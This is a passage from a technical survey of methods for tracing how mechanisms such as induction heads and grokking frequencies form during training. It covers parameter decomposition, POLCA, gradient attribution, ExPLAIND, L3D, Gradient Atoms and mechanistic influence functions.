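Tracing the frequencies to training examples may also be uninformative on this task, because every pair involves every frequency and every training step uses all the training pairs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead examines which statistics of the whole training set lead gradient descent to the frequencies, and why the frequencies develop almost independently of one another. That seems more promising here than looking for the pairs responsible. Memorised pieces, by contrast, should trace back to their own pairs, so they are a useful check on attribution methods.

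### The induction head

An induction head depends on a specific pattern in the text, so it fits the assumption of sparse use much better. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith applied SPD to a toy induction-head model with two attention layers, one head per layer, and no MLPs. Each training text was a random sequence with a special token at a random position and again at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance.

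The model solves this in two steps. In the first layer, the token after the special one attends to its predecessor and records that it follows the special token. In the second layer, the final special token attends to a token with that record and copies its identity. Each attention head uses three matrices. The query matrix determines what a position attends to, the key matrix determines which queries the position matches, and the value matrix determines what information it passes on.

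SPD found 11 subcomponents in the second layer's value matrix and one in each of the other five matrices. About five of the 11 were active at a time, at the position of the token to be copied. Christensen and Riggs Smith suggest that this matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. They also confirmed that the first layer uses position information to find the previous token. Its key matrix matches each position with the next one, and when they left the position information out of the query, attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

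The circuit recovered from the toy model is simpler than one should expect from a language model. The same special token always triggers the copying, so one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are enough to match it. A real induction head has to match whatever token repeats, so its query and key matrices need many more directions. The decomposed toy model's final output was almost identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention pattern differed by a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 for the second layer. The decomposition was trained only on the final prediction, so the difference may lie at positions that don't affect that prediction.

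Christensen and Riggs Smith decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents but didn't look for induction heads. Three of the subcomponents, in the first layer's MLP, responded to parts of the athletes' names. Suppressing those for one athlete made the right sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected the fact in only one direction. With so little text, a decomposition can use spare subcomponents to form a smaller circuit that the original model doesn't have. To discourage this, the researchers replaced only some of the layers at a time during training.

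Both experiments decomposed finished models and reported no intermediate checkpoints. Extending the toy experiment to a series of checkpoints looks fairly easy, because five of the six matrices have only one subcomponent, which would make matching almost trivial. The curves could also show whether the first layer develops before the second or alongside it. The first layer's mark is useless until the second layer can detect it, so if the first layer's pieces grow early, their size curves should rise well before their removal curves. If the two layers develop together, all the curves should rise at about the same time.

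For a real language model, the targeted method of Vigouroux and Sharkey could decompose each checkpoint using only repeated sequences. They tested the method's consistency by decomposing the 67-million-weight model on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", first together and then separately. Of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs, and 32 of those served both prompts. This is encouraging for matching subcomponents across checkpoints, although the test was easy because the two prompts are nearly identical.

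### Finding transitions through the loss

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) looked for transitions that, unlike those above, were not known in advance. They argue that a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden improvements, because each affects only some examples and they happen at different times. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in loss by example and by direction in weight space.

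POLCA takes its directions from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. At regular intervals it adds the direction with the strongest curvature that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For each example and each direction, it then estimates:

```
change in loss  ≈  slope of the example's loss along the direction
                   × movement of the weights along the direction
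                   + a correction for curvature
```

If an example's loss has a slope of −2 along a direction and the weights move 0.1 along it, the movement lowers that loss by about 0.2. Adding up these changes over training gives a curve for each example and direction. POLCA drops the directions along which the average loss rose, since these mostly reflect oscillation, then clusters examples with similar curves.

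Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. In the best of these clusters, only 51% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA cluster. 36% of POLCA's clusters showed a sudden improvement after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves did.

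The 97% figure somewhat overstates the method's performance, because POLCA clusters the examples separately for each of up to 50 directions and so has many more chances to produce one very pure cluster. A cluster from one of the two leading directions still reached 90%, which is harder to explain by luck.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions kept for analysis had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as commas that follow a parenthetical phrase. Along one direction, the loss for noun phrases that rename another noun rose when the loss for similar phrases that don't fell, and vice versa. The researchers refined the labels by hand, and the main experiments don't test whether altering a direction removes the corresponding skill.

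POLCA can show that a cluster of examples improved together because the weights moved in a particular direction. A sparse decomposition can't show this, because it describes the weights at one checkpoint and not the effect of moving them. However, the examples in a cluster benefited from the movement and may not have caused it.

Sparse components have other advantages over POLCA's directions, each of which can involve every weight in the network. POLCA doesn't test whether the network's output depends on a direction for a particular input. Because the directions are perpendicular, two mechanisms with overlapping weights can't each have their own direction. POLCA would also miss a mechanism that forms before it affects the loss, such as the first step of an induction circuit, while a decomposition might at least reveal it in the weights or the Delta-component.

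### Blocking the movement

Honarvar's *Mode Dynamics*, unlike POLCA, tests whether learning depends on a direction in weight space. He trained a transformer with 13,472 parameters on a small induction task and recorded its weights every 10 steps. He factorised the weight updates into directions, or modes, and ranked them by their effect on the output. He then restarted training from the same initial weights and removed the part of every gradient that lay along the leading modes, so the weights could move in any direction except those.

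The two controls matter because blocking any large movement might slow learning. One control blocked modes that moved a similar amount but affected the output less. The other shuffled the leading modes' entries within each weight matrix. The table gives accuracy on unseen sequences at step 7,000, averaged over five seeds. Without blocking, accuracy was 95.7%.

| What was blocked | 1 mode | 3 modes | 5 modes |
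|---|---|---|---|
| Leading modes | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement, smaller effect | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Shuffled leading modes | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

These particular directions clearly mattered for learning within the time allowed. But blocking five modes did less harm than blocking three, so the effect doesn't grow steadily with the number blocked. The blocked runs averaged between 35% and 48% when training stopped at step 10,000, and they might have recovered with more training. Choosing the modes requires a completed run, so the experiment can't predict a transition. The model has only one layer, so it can't use the two-step circuit that Christensen and Riggs Smith found. Every pair of tokens in the test sequences also appeared in training.

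The modes account exactly for every recorded change in the weights, including changes that a sparse decomposition might leave in its Delta-component. However, they don't correspond to identifiable circuits, and a mode can combine parts of several mechanisms that developed at the same time. In Pythia-70M, 20 of 50 modes reproduced 97% of the variation in how token scores changed, but never gave the same top prediction as the trained model. With 101 checkpoints and 80 of 100 modes, the top predictions agreed 64% of the time.

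A parameter component is also a direction in weight space, so researchers could apply Honarvar's blocking test to one. They would decompose the final model, restart training, and remove the part of each gradient that lies along the component. If the mechanism still formed with different weights, the component would be one of several possible implementations, and its training history would be weaker evidence of why the model learned the behaviour. No one appears to have published this experiment.

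### Public runs on which to try it

575-lab's modulo-113 run is probably the most convenient one for testing the predictions about grokking. It has 400 checkpoints, one every 100 epochs, and 80 of the intervals between them fall within the period when circuits formed in Nanda and colleagues' run. The model has only about 226,000 weights, about 300 times fewer than the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The release includes the share and purity of every frequency over time, which can be compared with the component curves. It also includes a modulo-53 run with 200 checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also provide checkpoints of their model.

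Researchers could measure how much onsets vary between runs using *Federated grokking*, a collection of 36,298 checkpoint files from 664 runs. It includes one-layer transformers trained on modulo-113 addition. Many of the runs use federated averaging, which trains several copies of a model on separate data and repeatedly averages them, so the ordinary centralised runs are a better place to start.

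The Pythia checkpoints are the obvious choice for studying induction heads in real language models, since Honarvar, Ge and He and their colleagues have already used other methods to study Pythia's training. The toy induction model would need a new training run with frequent checkpoints, but it is small enough that researchers could repeat the run with many seeds and decompose each checkpoint several times.

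## Expressing training gradients in terms of components

Comparing a component's size at two checkpoints shows how much it grew in between, but not which training texts made it grow. To find out, researchers could describe each update as changes to existing subcomponents plus new ones outside their span, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest. The span is every sum of scaled copies of the existing subcomponents. In practice, it is hard to distinguish modifying an old component from creating a new one.

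### One update, several descriptions

Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, made of two components. P is the top-left entry, so it reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 0). Q is the bottom-right entry, so it reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 1). One training step adds this update:

```
 [ 0.3  0   ]
 [ 0.2  0.1 ]
```

P grows by 0.3 and Q by 0.1. The squares of these two changes sum to 0.10, and the squares of all the entries sum to 0.14, so growth in P and Q covers 71% of the squared update. What remains is the 0.2 in the bottom-left corner, which adds some of the first input number to the second output number. This could mean any of the following:

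- P now writes somewhere new, (1.3, 0.2) instead of (1.3, 0).
- Q now reads something new, (0.2, 1.1) instead of (0, 1.1).
- A new component has appeared that reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1).

The updated matrix is the same in all three cases, so its outputs can't distinguish them. The outputs differ only when someone removes a component. On the input (1, 0), the output is (1.3, 0.2). If the 0.2 belongs to P, P alone produces this output. Otherwise, the output needs two components. VPD's preference for few components per input therefore favours assigning the 0.2 to P. But if later layers use the two output numbers on different texts, VPD's penalty on frequent use may favour putting the 0.2 in a separate component.

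The amount by which a text strengthens a component has a simple form. At one position in the text, let x be the input to the matrix, and let e be the error signal, a list of how fast the loss would rise with each number the matrix outputs. The gradient for the matrix is the product e xᵀ. For a component with write direction u and read direction v, both of length 1, a step of plain gradient descent gives:

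```
change in strength  =  − learning rate × (u · e) × (v · x)
```

So training on a text strengthens a component only if the component responds to its input and more output along u would lower the loss. For a longer text, the contributions from all positions add up.

If the output on a text is the same at every strength of a component from zero to full, the loss has zero slope along that strength, so the text can't push the component to become stronger or weaker. Only texts that use an established component can rescale it. When a component is just forming, at size 0.001 for example, removing it changes almost nothing, so VPD would give it a causal importance of zero. The loss may still fall steeply as the component grows, so the texts that first build it may push it before any of them measurably uses it.

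Real components overlap, so projecting an update onto each one separately can be misleading. Suppose two unit-length components have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and an update equals the first. The separate projections give 1 and 0.6, as if both components had grown. A least-squares fit, which finds the combination of all components closest to the update, correctly gives 1 and 0. The fit normally has a unique solution even when a matrix has more subcomponents than rows or columns, because the largest sets have 3,584 subcomponents, far fewer than the matrix's 2.4 million entries.

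### Why span can't define creation

The model has 67 million weights, about 28 million of them in the decomposed matrices. Rescaling the 9,972 live subcomponents can move the decomposed weights in at most 9,972 independent directions, about 0.04% of the total. A random update would have about 0.04% of its squared size in these directions, so a real update would need a larger share to support the claim that training mainly strengthens and weakens existing subcomponents.

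Modification covers far more. A component that keeps its read vector can change its write vector in any direction, and the reverse. If the read vectors in a matrix span its whole input space, changes to the write vectors alone can produce any update at all. In the identity example, P and Q together read every possible input, so this works for any four numbers:

```
 [ a  b ]     P's write vector changes by (a, c)
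 [ c  d ]     Q's write vector changes by (b, d)
```

Nothing could then count as new. The calculation is similar when the vectors span only part of the space. If the write vectors span a fraction p of the output dimensions and the read vectors span a fraction q of the input dimensions, modifications cover this share of all possible updates:

```
share covered  =  1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)
```

The model's second layer has an average of 141 live subcomponents per matrix. Modifying 141 independent subcomponents can cover 33% of all directions in a 768 × 768 matrix, and modifying 618, the first layer's average, would cover 96%. A random update to a first-layer matrix would therefore be almost entirely new if only rescaling counted as old, but almost entirely old if modification counted too.

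Span alone is not enough to define when a component is created. One option is to limit how far a component can turn before it counts as a different one. A 5-degree turn in its write vector can reasonably be called a modification, but after 80 degrees little of the old function is likely to remain. The limit should depend on how much the vector varies between decompositions of the same checkpoint.

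Another option is to require the leftover part of the updates to build up in a consistent direction. A hundred leftover changes of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all point the same way, but typically to only about 0.1 if their signs are random. This requirement would distinguish a forming mechanism from noise, but not a new mechanism from a gradual change to an old one.

The most defensible option is probably not to describe any single update as creating a component. Researchers would first identify new components by matching components between two checkpoints. They could then use the gradients between those checkpoints to find which texts pushed a new component, without having to decide which step created it.

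### Adding up pushes over many steps

With plain gradient descent and fixed directions u and v, the pushes from every example at every step between two checkpoints sum exactly to uᵀ(W_later − W_earlier)v, the change along the component. Researchers can check their calculations by comparing the two.

The total change in a component can be small even when training examples push it strongly in opposite directions. If recipes push a component up by 5 and news articles push it down by 4, the component grows by 1, and the recipes account for 500% of its growth. Reporting the upward and downward pushes separately is better than giving each group a percentage of the net change.

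Momentum spreads each text's gradient over the current update and later ones. With a common setting, 10% of the gradient enters the current update, 9% enters the next, 8.1% the one after that, and so on, with the total approaching 100%. If the model trains on a text in the fifth-to-last update before a checkpoint, those last five updates include only 41% of the text's gradient.

Adam also divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. This can turn an update away from the component along which the gradient points. Suppose the gradient calls for more of A, the component from the first section that reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 1). On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size:

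```
 gradient descent        Adam
    [ 2  2 ]           [ 1  1 ]
    [ 1  1 ]           [ 1  1 ]
```

Adam's update writes (1, 1) instead of (2, 1), and its cosine with A is 0.95. Researchers should therefore project the update the optimiser made rather than the raw gradient.

The division also makes each example's effect depend on the others. Suppose that on Adam's first step, one example has a gradient of 1 for some weight and another has a gradient of 9. Splitting credit for the step in proportion to their gradients gives them 10% and 90%. But removing either example would leave the step unchanged, because Adam would divide the remaining gradient by its own size and move the weight just as far.

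Weight decay changes components without a push from any training example. One of the grokking experiments below uses a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 4, which shrinks every weight by 0.4% per step. A component of size 3 then needs a total push of 3 every 250 steps to stay the same size. Over a long run, the texts that maintain a component could therefore receive far more credit than the texts that built it. To find the texts that built it, researchers should add up pushes only over the interval in which the component formed.

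The sum also omits indirect contributions. If a chess commentary changes a component only because the model learned to recognise chess notation from earlier texts, the sum still attributes the whole change to the commentary.

Storage is manageable if the components are known in advance. The 67-million-weight model was trained on roughly 100 million texts of 512 tokens. Storing one number per text for each live subcomponent would take about 4 terabytes, while storing the full gradients of the decomposed matrices would take about 11,000 terabytes. But researchers only have the final components after training, so they would need to repeat the run to collect the numbers.

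Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, did this for activation features. They trained small transformers and fitted a direction in the final activations to each feature. They then repeated the training with the same random seed and data order, measuring how much the update at every step moved each feature towards its final form. To handle Adam, they kept a separate momentum average for each part of the gradient, so that the parts added up to the actual step.

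Their parts were routes through the network rather than training examples. A feature can develop at a position because it helps predict the next token, because later positions use it through attention, or because the same weights are useful elsewhere. One of their models learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the features were the states of the board's squares. For squares that affected the next legal moves, helping with the immediate prediction contributed between 2.85 and 12.38 (a 95% confidence interval, in the units of their score). For squares that didn't, the interval was −4.69 to 2.74, so there was no clear contribution. Sums over a whole training run can therefore separate the causes of a feature, and the same approach should work for groups of training texts.

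However, a run cannot always be repeated exactly, as 575-lab found with grokking. Anyone using a repeated run should check that its checkpoints match the originals.

### ExPLAIND: splitting predictions by weight, example and step

The sums so far explain a component's strength. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, explain a model's predictions instead, by splitting each one among all the weights, training examples and training steps. For one weight, one example and one step, the influence is:

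```
influence  =  average slope of the prediction as that weight changes
              × the part of the weight's change that comes from the example
```

The slope has to be an average because it can change during a step. If the prediction is w² and w moves from 1 to 3, the slope at the start is 2, which would give a change of 2 × 2 = 4. The average slope over the step is 4, which gives the correct change of 8. ExPLAIND estimates this average from the slopes at points along the straight line between the old and new weights. The final prediction is the untrained model's prediction plus all the influences and a separate term for weight decay.

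For a transformer trained on modular addition, the method reproduced only 75% of the model's answers with 10 points per step, but all of them with 100. With 100 points, it also reproduced every answer of two small image classifiers.

ExPLAIND traces momentum back to the examples that contributed to it, but takes Adam's divisors as given. The split is therefore exact for the actual run, but the example with gradients of 1 and 9 shows why it needn't predict what would happen without a given text. Eichin and colleagues say they didn't design the scores for such predictions, but they tested them by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of the data. On one task, the scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with the retrained models' predictions, compared with 0.05 for two standard attribution methods. On the other task, one of the standard methods did better except when they left out very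 few examples.

### What ExPLAIND found in two models

Eichin and colleagues applied the method to a transformer learning addition modulo 113. Accuracy on the training pairs was nearly perfect by step 800, and accuracy on new pairs reached 100% at step 1,939. While the model memorised, the output layer had the most influence. Influence then shifted to the attention and MLP layers in the middle, and the number embeddings became important only later. The influence of both the training data and weight decay peaked around step 1,700, and weight decay was relatively more important after that.

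Nanda and colleagues described the last phase of grokking as the removal of memorised answers. Eichin and colleagues add that the outer layers adjust to the way the middle layers have already learned to represent sums. To test this, they copied the attention layer and the first MLP matrix of the finished model into a new network with random weights elsewhere. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Copying the attention layer alone also worked. They also put the finished model's outer layers into intermediate checkpoints, which raised the checkpoints' accuracy.

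These transplants are good evidence that the middle layers contain something reusable, but they don't test ExPLAIND's attributions to individual training pairs. On this task, every training pair influenced predictions across the whole test set, and the pattern of influence gradually came to depend on the sums modulo 113. This fits the earlier expectation that no small group of pairs is responsible for a particular frequency.

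The second study used EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Eichin and colleagues had 37 checkpoints but not the full training data, so for each checkpoint they drew one new batch of 3,072 sequences with the same mix of languages as the original data and simulated a single update. They split the resulting change in loss on other text. At first, most of the improvement came from MLP layers, starting with those near the input and then those near the output. After about step 60,000, the attention layers contributed more.

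The influences reproduced the simulated loss changes almost exactly, with an average error of about 0.00000004 against an average change of −0.0006. This confirms the calculation for 37 single steps, but it doesn't show that those steps represent the thousands of updates between checkpoints. In an image classifier, Eichin and colleagues could leave out only about 40% of the steps before the sum stopped matching the model's predictions. Widely spaced checkpoints also make it impossible to trace momentum back to individual texts, because the saved average combines many earlier batches.

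ExPLAIND's smallest unit is a single weight, and these studies group the weights by layer. Grouping them by parameter component instead looks feasible. A least-squares fit would approximate each example's part of the update as a set of changes in component strength. Multiplying each change by the average slope of the prediction with respect to that strength would give the component's contribution, and a separate term would account for whatever the components don't cover. This would show how much a text changed a prediction by strengthening a particular mechanism, but no published study appears to have tried it.

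### Learning the directions from gradients

Projecting gradients onto VPD's subcomponents assumes that a decomposition of the weights also describes how the weights change. Other researchers have looked for patterns in the gradients directly.

An informal experiment from around 2023 did this one weight at a time. The researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and recorded how each text changed each weight, which took 882 gigabytes. They kept the 1,000 largest changes per step and looked for words that were unusually common in the texts that caused them. For one neuron in the last layer, "war" stood out. Setting that neuron to zero changed the prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after.

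The approach worked less well in the first layer. Zeroing one neuron there changed predictions of 330 different tokens, but only eight of them had been identified from the gradients. The researchers noted that features spread over many neurons would need a different set of directions, which they left to future work.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, learn such directions. Their method, L3D, works as follows:

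1. For each input, pick another input at random and use the model's output on it as a reference.
2. Compute the gradient of the difference between the two outputs with respect to the weights.
3. Multiply this gradient by a learned matrix to get one number for each candidate direction.
4. Keep only the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch.
5. Rebuild the gradients from the directions that remain, and adjust the directions to reduce the error.

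These gradients use another input's output as the target instead of the correct answer, so they differ from the gradients that trained the model. Unlike training gradients, they don't vanish once the model has learned a task. In *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), models were often so confident about the correct German article that the gradient was almost zero, so the researchers used gradients towards wrong articles instead. Their method compressed each gradient into a single number and learned to turn that number back into a weight change, but they had to choose the grammatical contrast in advance.

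Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on toy models with known mechanisms, then on parts of two real models. The last column gives the size of the part that the directions failed to rebuild, relative to the size of the gradient:

| Model | Directions | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs compressed into 2 dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| Weighted sums of 10 inputs | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of 5 inputs, with four hidden layers | 5 | 32% |
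| One attention block of an 8-million-parameter story model | 100 | 40% |
| One block of an image classifier | 100 | 23% |

In the toy models, each direction corresponded to one input. In another test, where 30 inputs became active in groups of five, L3D found one direction per group and left two directions unused. Moving the weights along a direction mostly changed the matching outputs, even in the model that computes squares.

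The high error for squares probably comes partly from the 10% limit, which allowed an average of less than one of the five directions per input. In the story model, many of the 100 directions had a recognisable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". The image classifier had a lower error, but its directions were harder to interpret and 40% of them were never active. Chrisman and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they used little computation or tuning.

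L3D's directions don't have to add up to the weights, and their signs are arbitrary. We can use them to find which weight changes would affect the model's behavior on an input, but not to measure how much of a mechanism the model already has. They also rely on the effects of very small changes, the same weakness that led researchers to replace APD's gradient estimates with ablations.

The choice of reference could be useful for studying training. Chrisman and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs of different models on the same input, though they didn't test this. With two checkpoints of one model, the gradient would point from the earlier checkpoint's output towards the later one's, and L3D could learn which directions account for the difference.

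### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) decomposes gradients of the actual training loss. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on 5,000 instruction-response pairs, training only a LoRA with 2.2 million weights. The method takes one gradient for each training document, reduces it to 6,800 numbers, and corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It then scales all the gradients to the same length and learns 500 directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few atoms approximates each gradient.

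Rosser scored each atom by its coherence, the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most. Only five atoms scored above 0.5:

- short factual questions (0.725)
- grammar correction (0.672)
- yes/no classification (0.647)
- simple arithmetic (0.643)
- classification into several categories (0.614)

Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 scored lower. There is therefore little evidence that most of the 500 atoms describe anything the model learned from a group of documents together, and Rosser says that most are noise or overly broad mixtures. The coherent ones grouped documents by type of task rather than by subjects such as history or science.

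To test whether atoms affect behaviour, Rosser added and subtracted five of them from the weights at five strengths each. The table gives the share of 100 test responses that showed the behaviour, with the highest and lowest values across all settings:

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with yes, no, true or false | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
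| Contains a block of code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asks for missing information | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Uses a bulleted list | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Uses a numbered list | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is strong evidence that this atom controls a specific behaviour, since random damage to the weights is unlikely to produce so many lists. The decreases are weaker evidence because the main experiments don't include random changes of the same size, and the model lost coherence when Rosser applied the yes/no atom strongly. Small increases, such as the one from 58% to 59%, could easily be due to chance, especially since the table reports the best of ten settings.

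Coherence also didn't predict the size of the effect, since the atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest coherence scores of the five. An atom's documents can share a gradient direction that has little effect on behaviour, and a direction can have a large effect even when the documents' gradients are less aligned.

The method has two limitations for tracing how components formed. It computes all the gradients at one set of weights, so it describes how each document would change the model at that point, not how it changed the model during fine-tuning. Scaling the gradients to the same length also removes the distinction between documents that would change the weights a lot and documents the model has already learned. Applying the same kind of sparse decomposition to the updates recorded during training, at their original sizes, could fix both problems.

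### When the final components don't fit the early gradients

All the methods above need a set of directions, and the directions that describe a finished mechanism may not describe the gradients that started it. Take again the piece that always reads (1, 0) but writes (1, 0) at first and (0, 1) later:

```
    start          middle          end
 [ 0  0 ]        [ 1  0 ]        [ 0  0 ]
 [ 0  0 ]   →    [ 0  0 ]   →    [ 1  0 ]
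```

The texts before the middle checkpoint contribute 0 along the final component and the later texts contribute 1, so the later texts appear to have built the whole component. If we measure along the component at the middle checkpoint instead, the early texts contribute 1 and the later texts contribute −1, so the later texts appear to have destroyed it. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows that the early texts built a component that the later texts then changed.

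Smaller rotations cause the same problem to a lesser degree. If a component's read and write vectors are both 45 degrees from their final directions, a push of 1 along the current component counts as 0.5 along the final one. At 80 degrees, it counts as 0.03. Ge and colleagues found that the directions of many activation features in Pythia turned sharply around step 1,000, so a basis taken from the final checkpoint may be especially poor before then.

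Rofin and colleagues use the final feature throughout, which is consistent if the question is what moved the model towards that feature. It is less suitable for finding everything the feature depended on, because an early update would receive negative credit if it moved the activations away from their final form, even if it also built something that later learning depended on.

The alternative is to decompose several checkpoints and update the directions along the way. The change in a matched component's strength then has two parts:

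```
u₂ᵀW₂v₂ − u₁ᵀW₁v₁  =  u₂ᵀ(W₂ − W₁)v₂  +  (u₂ᵀW₁v₂ − u₁ᵀW₁v₁)
```

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the earlier and later checkpoints. The part with W₂ − W₁ comes from training and can be divided among examples. The part in brackets comes only from measuring the old weights along new directions, so no example should get credit for it. In the matrix above, the component has strength 1 at both the middle and the end. Its change is 0 because the training part is 1 and the part in brackets is −1.

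Updating the directions reintroduces the matching problem. VPD runs on the same weights disagree so much that the part in brackets could be large even when training has changed nothing. This approach would therefore work best for components that recur across seeds.

Before tracing anything to examples, researchers could check how serious the problem is by taking updates from different stages of training. For each update, they would measure how much the final components cover by rescaling alone, then compare that with the coverage from a nearby checkpoint's components and from the same number of random directions. If the final components cover late updates well but early ones no better than random directions do, they are a poor guide to the texts that started the mechanism. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published this comparison for VPD.

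## Influence functions aimed at a single mechanism

Influence functions estimate how a component would have turned out if a given text had been left out of training, without repeating the run. Adding up pushes shows only which texts moved the component during one run, and leaving out a text would have changed how the remaining texts pushed. Researchers mostly use influence functions to explain a model's loss on a test text, but the same calculation works for any smooth function of the weights, such as how strongly one attention head copies or how large one parameter component is.

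### Deriving the score

Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss. We then give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises this instead:

```
average loss  +  ε × loss on z
```

At the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, so the only gradient left is the one from z, and the minimum moves. How far it moves depends on H, the Hessian of the average loss. If the weights change by d, the gradient of the average loss changes by about Hd. At the new minimum, this change cancels the gradient from z:

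```
H d  +  ε × (gradient of loss on z)  =  0

d  =  − ε × H⁻¹ (gradient of loss on z)
```

To find the effect on some measured quantity f, we multiply d by the gradient of f and divide by ε:

```
influence of z on f  =  − (gradient of f) · H⁻¹ (gradient of loss on z)
```

A positive score means that giving z more weight increases f.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with half the squared error as the loss. The best w is their mean, 3. Here H is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence of the 6 on w is 3. Removing one of n examples corresponds to an ε of −1/n, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower w by 1, to 2. The true answer is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The prediction is off because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in how much an example counts in the loss, and removing the 6 removes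 a third of the data.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss has positive curvature in every direction. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, point out that large generative models rarely meet these conditions. A checkpoint from the middle of training doesn't meet them, so it is safer to read its score as the effect on f of one small update on z, corrected for curvature. Chen and colleagues give a similar interpretation in an appendix.

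H is far too large to compute for a language model. A single 768 × 3,072 matrix has 2.4 million weights, so its part of H has about 5.6 trillion entries. Researchers instead use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats different layers separately. A matrix's gradient is e xᵀ, where e is the error signal and x is the input. If e and x were statistically independent, the curvature could be computed from two much smaller matrices, S (the average of e eᵀ) and A (the average of x xᵀ), which together have about 10 million entries. Because e and x are only approximately independent, EK-FAC takes its directions from S and A but measures the curvature along each direction from real gradients. A small added constant, called damping, keeps directions with almost no curvature from producing enormous scores.

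### How MDA scores texts for one attention head

Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA) is the method behind the retraining experiments by Chen and colleagues. It replaces the loss on a test text with a measure of what one unit does. For an induction head, it has four steps:

1. **Find the head.** Chen and colleagues gave the model random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. An induction head makes each token in the copy attend to the token that came next the first time. They scored every head on this and chose the strongest.
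2. **Find the window.** They looked for the steps over which this score rose from its early level of about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.
3. **Define f.** On repeated random sequences, f is the amount that the head's own output adds to the score of the correct next token.
4. **Score the texts.** They computed the gradient of f and the gradient of each text's loss, using only the head's own weights, and combined them with the EK-FAC curvature of those weights.

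Besides its query, key and value matrices, a head has an output matrix that writes the result back into the main activation stream. MDA treats the query and key matrices as one block because attention depends on the product of their outputs. It scores the value and output matrices separately and adds the three scores. For previous-token heads, which perform the first half of the induction circuit, f is the average attention to the preceding token, so MDA uses only the query and key matrices.

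The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show a head forming, so Chen and colleagues trained the four smallest Pythia models themselves and saved them more often. They scored every text in the window, because a sample might have missed rare but important ones. The table shows the settings for induction heads:

| Model size | Training steps scored | Texts scored | Texts removed | Texts repeated |
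|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000 to 1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000, at step 900 |
| 31 million | 0 to 1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000, at step 800 |
| 70 million | 0 to 999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000, at step 700 |
| 160 million | 0 to 799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000, at step 600 |

Each training step uses 1,024 texts, so repeating 100,000 high-scoring texts is equivalent to about 98 extra steps on only those texts. A fair comparison therefore needs a run that repeats the same number of random texts, and Chen and colleagues included one.

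### What the high-scoring texts have in common

The 10% of texts with the highest positive scores accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. These texts contained a lot of repetition that an induction head could copy. Besides LaTeX and XML, they included program code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. One XML file listed colour settings, each encoded as a long string almost identical to the others.

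Chen and colleagues then tested whether the scores do more than detect repetition. They built a control set that matched the high-scoring texts in repeated token pairs and triples, subject area, and predictability. Repeating the texts chosen by MDA strengthened the induction head more than repeating the control texts did, so MDA seems to capture something beyond simple repetition. Scores based only on the head's attention pattern worked less well than scores based on what the head adds to the correct token, so it helps to measure the head's whole function.

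Chen and colleagues also took the 100,000 texts with the highest scores for one induction head in the 14-million-weight model and scored them for every other head. The scores were about ten times higher for induction heads than for most other heads. This suggests that MDA is not just selecting texts with a high loss, since those should affect all heads. It also means that the scores do little to explain why this particular head became an induction head rather than its neighbour.

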